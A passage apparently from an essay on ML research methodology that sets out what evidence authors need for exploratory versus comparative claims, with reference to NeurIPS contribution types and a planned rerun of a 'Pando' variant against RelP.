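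NeurIPS (2026) already does something similar in its reviewing guidelines. Authors choose a contribution type, and reviewers apply the criteria for that type. The "Concept & Feasibility" type is for very original ideas that are too broad to validate in a single paper, though authors must still support their claims strongly. Another type is for negative results, and it requires authors to do more than show that an experiment failed. The guidelines don't mention error bars. Lan and colleagues go further and propose a platform where researchers can post partial results, failed replications and criticism at any time, which would suit many exploratory findings better than a paper.

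Authors making an exploratory claim, such as "this change looks promising", should report at least both methods' scores on the same units, the number of units, roughly how many variants they tried, and which data they used to choose among them. They should also release the individual predictions if they can. A paired interval is useful but optional, provided they present the result as something to test and don't rank the methods. The 0.6-point gain in the coding agent's log, attributed there to a two-line instruction, would be fine to report as an exploratory claim.

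To claim that one method is better, researchers need a paired interval from data that played no part in choosing the method, and they need to state the unit of analysis and the sources of variation. They also need to give the baseline the same prompt and other help as the proposed method, and count every variant they tried. If they claim that the gain transfers, they should report it separately for each new scenario. If they claim that the gain matters, or that two methods are equivalent, they need a margin fixed beforehand.

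For Pando's final variant, this would mean running it and RelP once more on about 120 to 225 new car-buying models, based on the earlier power calculation.
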